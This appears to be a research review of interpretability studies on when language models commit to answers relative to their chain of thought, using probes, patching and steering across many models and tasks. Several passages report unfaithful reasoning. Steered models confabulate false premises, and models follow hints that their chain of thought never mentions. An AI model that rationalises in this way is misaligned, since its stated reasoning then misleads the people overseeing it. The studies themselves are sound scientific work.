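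The candidate here is the remainder of a + b after division by 5. The plain sum would not work, because a linear probe can add two copied numbers with 100 per cent accuracy. It cannot get the remainder right for every pair. The probe's score for remainder k has the form f_k(a) + g_k(b). Among all the digit pairs with a given remainder, each value of a and each value of b occurs equally often, so the scores for k add up to the same total, T_k, over the pairs with any given remainder. If the probe were right on every pair, T_k would have to be greater than T_j on the pairs with remainder k and less than T_j on the pairs with remainder j, which is impossible because neither total changes.

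Beating the ceiling shows that the network has combined the two digits somewhere. It does not show that the network has added them, because almost any nonlinear mixture of two digits makes many combinations readable, including a + b and a − b. The operation swap deals with this by writing each problem twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. After removing what the copies explain, Merin measures the share of the remaining variance in the states that each candidate accounts for:

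D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), on plus problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), on minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a network favours differences regardless of sign, D₋ rises and D₊ falls by the same amount, so the preference cancels in I. The candidate passes if D₊ and D₋ are both positive, and I is reliably above zero and at least 0.30 of the share that the needed value explains. Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 synthetic sets of states that contained copies and generic mixtures but no sum or difference. The highest ratio among them was 0.19.

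The first version of the swap compared probe accuracies, and it failed a test with a known answer. One token before Qwen2.5-7B writes B, the model must have B, but a probe there also reads random functions of the two digits with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, so the correct function can't score noticeably higher. The version based on variance passed on fresh problems in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It tests only whether the value is present. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, it also gave a positive result at positions where the value was readable but unused.

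To test for use, Merin clamps the candidate's directions. If U is a matrix whose columns span those directions, and h* is the state from a partner problem with a different value, the clamp sets

h′ = h + U Uᵀ(h* − h)

and leaves the rest of the state alone. The copy control consists of first removing from U whatever overlaps with the directions of the copied digits. Without it, the clamp can slip the partner's digit into the state, and the model then computes the partner's result in the ordinary way. The value counts as used if the output switches to the one the partner's value implies in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than with random directions.

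The clamp works in cases where the answer is known. Applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B writes B, it made the model write the partner's B in 61 per cent of pairs, and random directions never did. In a harder case, the model has to give the capital of the country a city is in, without ever writing the country. Clamping the country's directions at the city's last token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier can identify the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 on, yet the clamp there changed nothing. Replacing the entire state there also changed nothing until after layer 20, so in those layers the answer doesn't depend on the country information at that position.

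The protocol's last tool is the whole-state patch, which replaces everything at a position. It requires no estimate of where in the state a value lies. If the patch has no effect at some position, a clamp that also has no effect there provides no information about the candidate. Researchers can also patch several positions at once, which blocks every route that passes through them.

### The arithmetic claim again

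Merin applied these tests to the level-3 problems ("A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?") in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the nine models in the original study. An ordinary probe for B again scored below the threshold before the chain, though somewhat higher than in the published study (0.64, against 50.5 per cent).

Merin got the clearest result by having the model answer directly, with no chain of thought. The first clamps in this setting were weak because B determines the answer within a set of related problems, so removing the directions of both the copies and the answer left only 35 to 54 per cent of B's direction. The whole-state patch avoids this difficulty. For example, "A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1" and "A = 1 + B, B = 4 + 1" both have the answer 6, but B is 4 in the first and 5 in the second. If the model computes B at its equation and passes it along, then moving the second problem's states into the first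 should make the model compute 2 + 5 and answer 7 instead of 6.

Five tokens separate B's equation from the answer digit: the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the letter and equals sign of the answer line. Merin replaced the states at all five after every layer, in 1,000 pairs that differed in the first digit of B's equation and 1,000 that differed in the second.

| Replaced after every layer | Both answers the same: model gives the answer that the partner's B implies | Answers differ: model gives the partner's answer |
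|---|---|---|
| The token of the digit that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| All five tokens after B's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| The equals sign only | not run | 5.4–5.8% |
| The other four tokens | not run | 1.1–2.0% |

The first column is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry B forward as a separate result. The final position seems to take the digits directly from their positions in the question, and to do so late, since replacing a digit's own token has almost no effect after layer 23 of 28. A model that had memorised the answers to such small problems might behave the same way, so the timing doesn't establish that the model ever computes B as a step. An ordinary probe reads B at up to 0.58 at the question mark, even though replacing the whole state there leaves the answer unchanged.

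The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. The pairs in the second column share the first equation's number but have different answers, so this test, unlike the other, can detect a finished answer on its way to the output. Merin had decided beforehand to count 10 per cent or more as a carried value and an upper bound below 2 per cent as none, and 8 per cent falls between. Most of the effect comes from the equals sign and appears only from about layer 20. That token may hold a weak early version of the answer or, equally, copies of the digits, and the test can't distinguish these because both problems have the same first number. Whether the effect would count against the published claim also depends on whether the equals sign belongs to the question or to the answer line.

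It is still unclear whether the model computes B early when it uses a chain of thought. The two digits are combined beyond the copy ceiling at both positions Merin examined in the prompt, but the operation swap is inconclusive. The states match the difference better than the sum on both plus and minus problems, with a small part that follows the sign. The same pattern appeared in a control three tokens before the model wrote B, so it doesn't show that B is absent. In a check of 40 pairs in the original format, replacing the whole state at either position from layer 12 on never changed the B that the model wrote. That fits the earlier evidence that the model works from the equation it restates in the chain, though it could still compute B early and not use it.

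Copied digits could also explain why patching the end of B's equation always switched the answer in the first version of the study by Kudo and colleagues. Merin tested this in the results-only format ("B = 5, A = 6"). Replacing either the whole state at the end of B's equation or only the copied digit's directions changed the written B in 96 per cent of pairs. A clamp on B's directions that kept the copy changed it in 30 per cent, and removing the copy reduced that to 2 per cent. Swapping the digit is therefore enough to produce the switch, and an early sum can explain little beyond that.

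The swap had no effect on Merin's 40 pairs in the full format. This does not necessarily conflict with the early result, because the model in the early experiment wrote its chain freely.

These results come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one level of problem and a restricted set of single-digit sums, and the relay patches used only problems that the model answers correctly. They make the published conclusion more credible for that model but provide no new evidence about the other eight, so the finding that nine models agree still depends on the original probes and patches.

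### The next name or the final answer

Probing within a chain of thought has another confound. A model that weighs several candidate answers writes their names as it goes, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is the eventual answer, a probe for the answer will succeed whether or not the model has decided on an answer.

Han and colleagues separate the two by training the same kind of probe twice on the same positions, once to predict the next candidate the model will mention (M) and once to predict its final answer (F). Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles where each candidate appears once, in the same role and in a random place, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. They asked Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write out their reasoning with thinking mode turned off. From each correct chain, they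 took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, and kept only cases where the right one had not yet appeared. M and F always differ at these positions.

They summarise the comparison as an emission gap:

Δ = [acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [acc(F) − E(1/K)]

where K is the number of candidates in a puzzle and E is the average over puzzles. The two baselines differ because M is never the right candidate. A probe that had learned only to rule out the right one would score 1/(K − 1) on M.

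In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe scored 0.966 for the next mention, against a baseline of 0.234, and 0.221 for the final answer, against a baseline of 0.186. Han and colleagues report the gap between these two gains over baseline as 0.696. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer, with a gap of 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe could read the next mention from layer 20 to the last layer, 32, while its score for the final answer stayed near baseline at every layer tested. So the effect isn't confined to the last layer, where the state has to predict the next token.

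The probe again favours imminent text when positions are aligned to where the model states its answer. It read F at 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the answer, the reading had fallen to 0.389. A researcher who looked only at the position just before the answer might take the high score as a sign that the model decided there, when the probe may simply have detected the next word.

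A low score for F could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's embedding (the vector that represents it) to the hidden states at several strengths and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy for F was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at a thirtieth, all above the 0.221 with nothing added. The probe can therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this kind. The model may still store its answer along other directions, which this check doesn't test.

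In an exploratory experiment on what information the model uses, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The next mention switched to the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement state came from a random position in the same chain. The final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no replacement. These results fit the view that the state before a name mostly determines that name. But the researchers did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, and a separate steering experiment failed its own check, so they draw no causal conclusion about the answer.

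### The reversal in Qwen3-8B

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. They measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter. At layer 22, over 467 questions, the probe for the next option mentioned beat this baseline by 0.230 and the probe for the final answer beat it by 0.628, a gap of −0.398. At layer 31 the gap was −0.403.

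The probe led its baseline by 0.402 even at positions where the model had not yet referred to any option letter, so the final answer's advantage doesn't seem to be an artefact of the model having already written it. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it tracked what the model would say rather than what was correct.

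The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because the final answer, F, is an easier target than the next mention. F stays the same throughout a chain, so one letter per question is enough to predict it. The next mention keeps changing, and a guesser that knew the best single letter for each question would score only 0.577 on it.

The reversal may not be due to the reasoning model, because nearly everything else changed too. The second test used exam questions instead of puzzles, with thinking mode on. Instead of one position per puzzle, it used every point in the thinking where the next option was mentioned within 64 tokens and was not the final answer. The first probe used a single hidden state, while the second could use all the states up to that point, as the probes in *Reasoning Theater* do. The second probe could therefore collect evidence about the answer from the whole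 text so far, which might by itself favour F.

Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the second method. Neither model produced usable statistics on the puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B only 2 of 12 next-mention probes lowered their training loss, and in Qwen3-8B one probe at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of −0.356 at layer 19. Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they wrote the rules for that run after an earlier training check had failed. On the 415 shared questions, the two models' gaps differed by 0.008, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.052.

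If that exploratory result holds up, Qwen3.5-4B shows both orders, one under each set-up, so the reversal doesn't require a difference between the two models. The task, the thinking mode, the positions and the probe would remain as possible causes, and no experiment has yet varied one of them alone.

### Checks for a cross-model claim

A probing result that is meant to hold across models needs a positive control in each model and on each task, because a probe can lose sensitivity when the setting changes. Han and colleagues could detect a planted signal at a tenth of full strength on their puzzles, but not on a public logic task (0.177 against a baseline of 0.173). Probes that fail to train should count as missing results, not as low scores. Sion (2026) adds in *Before the Choice* that even when a probe works, a null result rules out only what that probe could detect. Sion tested whether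 language models represent the paths they don't choose and found an accuracy of 0.521, indistinguishable from chance. The positive controls had passed, but Sion still does not conclude that the representations are absent.

Researchers also need to compare the probe with a predictor that never sees the hidden states. Sion's first probe scored 0.020 on matched pairs of problems, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's visible choice scored 0.195. A probe can also beat such a baseline in some models but not others. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes beat a control based on the words of the prompt across most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. That list does not include the other two models tested, which have 1B and 1.5B parameters. Without the control, a reader might treat high probe scores in all five models as one shared finding.

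Probes on chain-of-thought states can also use position as a shortcut. Later states tend to lead to correct answers more often, so a probe can do well by detecting how far along the chain a state is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link to particular questions. All 50 of its main probes still beat the shuffled version, by similar average margins in Llama 3.1 8B (0.284) and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.263). These margins are differences in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

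The next-mention control also belongs on this list, but it needs care on ordinary questions, where models tend to discuss options in order. When Han and colleagues shuffled the next-option labels for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the probe still scored 0.426, well above the one third they expected, and they withheld the result. A baseline for such tasks has to account for the usual order of the options.

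Comparing verdicts instead of effect sizes can make models look more different than they are. Han and colleagues also analysed a larger set of positions, including some after the right answer had appeared. In that set, the probe for F beat its baseline by 0.045 in Qwen3.5-4B and by 0.041 in Llama-3.1-8B, but their rule classed the answer as readable only in Qwen. The rule's threshold depends on the number of examples, which was 883 for Qwen and 663 for Llama.

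Finally, the models have to be different enough to support the claim. Three of the four models Han and colleagues studied descend from Qwen, as do both standard models in Merin's minimal-pair tests. A claim that models use a value also needs an intervention in each family, with a whole-state patch at the same position to show that the position matters. Merin's relay patches come closest to this standard but cover only one model.

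## Multiple-choice answers readable before the reasoning starts

The evidence on two-step sums mostly suggests that models work out the answer while they write. On questions with a few fixed answers, however, a simple probe can often predict the final answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. This holds in several model families. On some other tasks, similar probes cannot predict the answer until the last step of the chain.

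### Yes/no questions in two families

One line of experiments began with Gemma 2 9B and four yes/no tasks. A probe trained on 100 questions per task predicted the answer the model would give after its chain of thought, with an AUROC above 0.9 on three of the four tasks (guessing gives 0.5).

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extended this to five chat models that had no special training in long reasoning: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. In four separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, whether a statement follows from a short ordering puzzle, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

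Each prompt contains four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the hidden state at that last colon for 500 training questions and computed a direction w with the difference-of-means method used for steering. They subtracted the average state for questions the model eventually answered no from the average for those it answered yes, whether or not the answers were right. They then scored 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between their hidden states and w. The letters A and B stood for yes and no in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

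The table gives the best layer's AUC. The number in brackets is how many percentage points the model's accuracy changes when it writes a chain of thought instead of answering directly.

| Model | Anachronisms | Ordering puzzles | Social acts | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
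| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The tasks rank in almost the same order of readability in all five models. The answer is nearly always readable for anachronisms and social acts, a little less often for sport, and least often for the ordering puzzles. Model size makes a difference only on the two harder tasks, where the largest model of each family has the most readable answers.

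Cox and colleagues attribute the weak result on the puzzles to models computing those answers during the chain of thought, since written reasoning helps most on the puzzles. The averages only weakly support this explanation. Written reasoning helps almost as much on sport (9.4 points, against 9.7 on the puzzles), yet the average AUC is 0.91 on sport and 0.75 on the puzzles. When models are compared on the puzzles alone, the relation is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gains most from written reasoning and has the most readable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the least readable ones. The probe predicts the model's own answers, so a model that solves puzzles erratically may be hard to predict simply because the prompt doesn't determine its answer.

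A second experiment also complicates the explanation. The researchers took 50 correct answers per model and task, replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20 per cent of answers changed. The exceptions were Gemma 2 9B (52 per cent) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (32 per cent), both on sport. On the puzzles, 0 to 20 per cent changed, so the models mostly reached the same answers without the written steps, although the probe could not read those answers well at the colon. They may have worked out the answers in the last few passes, or favoured one answer whatever the puzzle was. Either way, a low AUC before the chain is weak evidence that the chain was needed.

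A model can abandon an answer that a probe reads almost perfectly before the reasoning starts, if the reasoning text contradicts that answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a chain that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, 52 to 78 per cent of answers changed on anachronisms, the task where the probe's AUC never fell below 0.988. On social acts, where answers were equally readable, 10 to 38 per cent changed.

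### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added αw to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best. They used questions that the model had answered correctly, steered it towards the wrong answer, and raised α in steps of 2 up to 20. As a control, they added vectors of the same size in a random direction perpendicular to w.

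An abstract of the same work under another title, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that over 50 per cent of answers flipped. The revised wording is only that answers often flip. The weaker wording is sensible, because a model too disrupted to process a yes/no question would flip its answer half the time by guessing, and the flip rate under the random push levels off at about 50 per cent. The relevant measure is how many more answers flip under the push along w than under the random one. The push along w flipped more for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disturb them less. The direction w works about equally well in all five models.

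The steered models justified their wrong answers in two typical ways. In a confabulation, the model states a false premise that supports the answer. For example, it claims that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which would make a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible. In a non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

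These two patterns are more common in some experiments than in others. In the early work on Gemma 2 9B, at one steering strength on the sport task, they accounted for 65 of 69 classified chains. In the five-model study, the researchers checked the consistency of their judge, GPT-5 mini, by having it label 200 randomly chosen chains a second time, and it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time. It had originally labelled 47 of them as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as a third kind, in which a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. This third kind becomes more common as steering gets stronger, as one would expect if steering were damaging the model's reasoning generally.

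Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to find a falsehood that fits the answer. They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer changing without help from the text, but they acknowledge a weakness in this second argument. They steered the model at every token, including those where it writes its final answer, so steering may simply have made "no" the more likely word at the end. Steering also leaves the state at the colon unchanged. It shows that a direction found there can influence the answer when added later, but not that the state at the colon determined the answer. Activation patching at the colon would test this more directly.

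The researchers repeated both experiments on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and on the other tasks it was considerably lower than in the five chat models. Steering barely did better than the random push on any task. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model depend more on its written reasoning, but they can't establish that from a single reasoning model whose architecture also differs from the chat models'.

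### Tool calls in reasoning models

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) also finds early decisions in reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in this case about whether to call a tool such as a search engine or calculator. The paper probed this choice in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, the AUC was above 0.9 for all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three.

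In both models, the AUC also dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same early peak, dip and recovery at two settings of reasoning effort, though the probe's early readings agreed less often with its final ones. The contrast with the model's weak results on yes/no questions suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself remove early decisions. Whether they appear seems to depend partly on what the model has to decide.

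Steering gave less uniform results. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a vector in the same way from the states before tool calls and before other replies, and used it to induce or prevent calls on 100 examples each. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength.

| Model and mode | Benchmark | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
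| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

GLM's decisions seem much harder to flip than Qwen's on one benchmark and much easier on the other, partly because the steering strength (α) differed. GLM's hidden states on BFCL are much larger, so the researchers used an α of 30 there and 12 everywhere else. Flip rates from different models therefore can't be compared unless the steering strength is scaled to the size of the hidden states. A vector from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions, so the effect does depend on the vector's direction.

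Thinking made Qwen easier to steer, perhaps because steering acts on every token and reasoning adds many more tokens. The reasoning often rationalised the choice that steering had induced. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally declined, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. Where they agreed, 53 of the 58 tool calls induced in Qwen on When2Call rested on invented facts or invented user intentions. In GLM on BFCL, the most common pattern when steering prevented a call was wavering between calling and not calling the tool (24 of 39 flips).

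The high AUC may partly reflect how the benchmarks are built. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and BFCL combines one set of questions where no tool fits with another where one does. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the request matches a listed tool, which the model can probably do in a single pass. Such a probe would still be useful for predicting behaviour, but an early decision would be unsurprising, and a classifier given only the prompt might do nearly as well.

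### Questions with four or five options

In a yes/no task, a probe can detect one concept, such as "implausible", that applies to every question. In a multiple-choice task, the correct letter varies, and the letters have no meaning that carries over between questions. The model may have identified the right option without yet representing its letter at the end of the prompt.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that models from three families encode an estimate of how correct each option is at the option's last few tokens and the delimiter after it. This estimate lies along a single "correctness direction". Pushing along that direction at a chosen option made the model write a chain of thought justifying that option, though this happened less often on questions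 that need step-by-step mathematics.

This can't be the only way models answer such questions. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that the mechanism isn't always available, and finds that models seem to use similar attention heads whether or not it is. For example, it isn't available when a prompt gives the options before the question, because the model then has to judge the options at some later position.

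Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last input token, to predict which option the model would choose after explaining itself. The probes beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets. They matched the model's eventual answer 88 per cent of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did poorly on MMLU and two other datasets. Probes trained to abstain when unsure made a prediction on 37 per cent of questions on average. The probes did worse on questions that led to longer outputs and better in larger models, and the best layer varied between tasks.

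In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a slightly different question, whether a hint will change a model's answer. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on questions from four datasets, pairing each question with a hint towards every option in turn. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a previous answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt that marked the correct choice. If the model switched to the hinted option, they counted its reasoning as motivated by the hint. They kept only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

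Nonlinear probes applied to the last layer before any reasoning predicted such switches with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and types of hint. GPT-5 nano did about as well in a related comparison after reading the entire chain of thought. An early signal therefore exists in all three families, but it is weaker than on the yes/no tasks, and the state need not contain an answer to produce it. The probes could instead be detecting that the question is hard for the model, since a model is probably more willing to give up an uncertain answer.

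The models differed more at the end of the chain, where Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to recover which option the prompt had hinted at. Accuracy was above 86 per cent in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, and lower but well above chance for Llama. The best layer was 20 of 36 in Qwen, 28 of 32 in Llama, and the last of 34 in Gemma, so the best relative depth differed too. Gemma, the smallest model, followed hints most often. Models resisted hints most on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and least on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

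In Qwen on MMLU, the hinted option was readable at layer 20 with 0.99 accuracy at the start of the chain. Accuracy fell to near chance (0.25) in the middle and rose back to 0.95 near the end. The initial 0.99 may reflect little more than a copy of the hint from the prompt. The later rise suggests that the model uses the hint again when it settles on an answer, even though the text never mentions the hint.

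### Tasks where the answer stays hidden until the last step

Xu and colleagues, whose work on planning opened the discussion of answer timing, compared 12 tasks directly. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small adapter for each layer that turns a hidden state into a prediction over the model's own vocabulary:

h̃ = GeLU(hA) B, then p = softmax(h̃W)

A and B are trained matrices that compress the state to 256 numbers and expand it again, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and W is the model's own output matrix, kept fixed. To predict the final answer, Xu and colleagues gave every task a fixed set of answers and trained the adapters on states from throughout the chain. The two models were Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the 12 tasks by reinforcement learning.

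Three tasks require many dependent steps. In Parity, the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it must decide whether a path connects two points in a list of links. In Subsum, it must find the last digit of the largest total it can make from a list of numbers without taking two neighbours. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on these tasks and on two knowledge benchmarks.

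| Task | Chance | Qwen3-32B, direct answer | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Trained 7B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 46.8 | 80.9 | 98.3 |
| Cycle | 50 | 45.4 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Subsum | 10 | 8.4 | 94.7 | 87.6 |
| MMLU | 25 | 78.8 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 78.4 |

On the first three tasks, the adapters' predictions at the start of the chain were near chance in both models. On parity, the probability given to the right answer was 0.51 in both models after the chain had counted the second-to-last digit. After the last digit, it jumped to 0.97 in the trained 7B model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On cycle, the answer appeared once the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

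Parity is an extreme case, because knowing the count for all but the last digit barely helps predict the answer if that digit is about equally likely to change it or not. In Xu and colleagues' printed example, 18 of the 41 digits are the target digit. The curve would therefore stay flat even if the model kept a perfect running count, so it can't distinguish a model that hasn't started counting from one that has nearly finished. It does show that neither model has the answer in advance, even though the whole sequence is in the prompt.

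On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, accuracy rose early in the chain of thought. On almost all tasks, however, this early signal gave fewer correct answers than Qwen3-32B did when answering directly with thinking turned off.

The two models also differed in how often the early signal was strong. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that skips the reasoning if the adapter's confidence is very high within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, the rule applied to 40.2 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions and 30.4 per cent of MMLU questions in the trained 7B model, but only 16.2 and 12.4 per cent in Qwen3-32B. It never applied to parity in either model. The rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points in the 7B model and 0.03 in Qwen3-32B. The 7B model had been trained on these tasks and writes chains about an eighth as long, so size is only one of several possible reasons for the differences.

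### How far task type explains the conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Xu and colleagues' two models differ in size, generation and training, yet both have flat curves on parity, cycle and subsum and early rises on the knowledge questions. The five chat models are just as similar in which yes/no tasks have easily readable answers. The weaker effects on mathematics in the ICML paper and the resistance to hints on algebra also support this explanation. A study of parity and a study of MMLU could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

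"Task type" may be a proxy for something more specific, such as whether the model can produce the answer in a few passes without writing. Consistent with this, Qwen3-32B performs no better than chance without reasoning on all three tasks with flat curves. But the ability to answer directly doesn't determine how readable the answer is. Qwen 2.5 7B gets 78.4 per cent of the ordering puzzles right without a chain, with an AUC of 0.778, whereas Gemma 2 2B gets 67.2 per cent of the sport questions right, with an AUC of 0.924. A sentence about sport may sound implausible as soon as the model has read it, while judging a puzzle statement requires comparing it with an arrangement, which the model may do only when it has to answer.

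In experiments on five small Qwen1.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B, the answer was not readable before the reasoning started. On simple arithmetic questions with three options, the models scored 34 to 49 per cent without reasoning, where chance is 33, and all but the smallest scored above 75 per cent with it. The accuracy of linear probes on the middle layer stayed near chance for most of the chain and rose only once the model had calculated the number it needed. This is what one would expect of a task that requires written steps, but the task explains the null result only in part.

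The same researcher then tried CommonsenseQA, where written reasoning barely helps, and the probes did even worse. This conflicts with the early signal that Xu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. But the probes' low scores early in the chain are weak evidence against that signal, because the probes largely failed even at the end, where the answer was about to appear. The two studies also used different models, layers and kinds of probe.

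GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case that task type does not explain. On the same questions about sport and social acts, its early answers were much less readable than those of the five chat models. Either something about its training or design also matters, or the probe works less well on it.

### What a high AUC can hide

A probe with an AUC above 0.9 can still make many mistakes. If the scores for yes and no cases followed bell curves of equal width, and there were equally many of each, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 would get about 82 per cent of answers right. At 0.75, the average for the ordering puzzles, it would get about 68 per cent. On a yes/no question, the probe also has to extract only one bit of information, so a faint cue that applies to many questions can raise the AUC considerably.

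The probe may be picking up a cue in the question's wording. "Keeping things clean" is acceptable and also sounds pleasant, so a probe that detects only the tone of the words could do well on social acts. Cox and colleagues partly accept this, and think the probe finds general concepts such as plausibility, whose presence determines the answer, rather than a stored statement of the answer. But the AUC would be the same whether the model relies on a concept or the words only evoke it in passing.

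The answer options can also contain clues to the correct answer, which a probe can pick up. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) removes the question and asks models to reason from the options alone, so above-chance accuracy comes from these clues. Xu and colleagues had to convert three mathematics datasets to multiple choice, using wrong options written by GPT-4.1. Any difference in style between those options and the real answers could produce an early signal even if the model had done no mathematics.

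Probes can also exploit models' preferences for certain letters. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen1.5 model chose C for 74 per cent of questions and never chose A. Probes trained to predict such models' intermediate answers initially gave promising results, and some of the early readings split into two groups. The researcher traced this to letter preferences that changed from one sentence of the chain to the next. Balancing the training data removed most of the effect.

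Xu and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they tried to predict the length of a reasoning chain from its first tokens. The predictions were good for parity and subsum, where longer inputs need longer chains, but poor for cycle, where chain length depends on the distance between two points and not on input length.

A probe can still reach a high AUC if the model sometimes reconsiders its first guess. The probe learns to predict the final answer, so it succeeds whenever the first guess survives. The average does not show how the probe performs when reasoning overturns the guess, and those cases may matter most. For example, the early and late readings of the tool-call decisions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time, so a substantial minority may have changed.

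*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares what probes read with the answer the model favours at each point. In arithmetic with carried digits, probes could read the carries at several places in the text, with similar accuracy in two differently trained versions of the model. The model's preferred answer changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends testing whether an early reading is stable and whether the model uses it before treating it as a commitment.

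## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater*, whose probes Han and colleagues partly copied, tracks the answer through entire chains of thought in two much larger models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented it at ICML in 2026. The two models are DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of the model whose yes/no answers were hard to read in advance.

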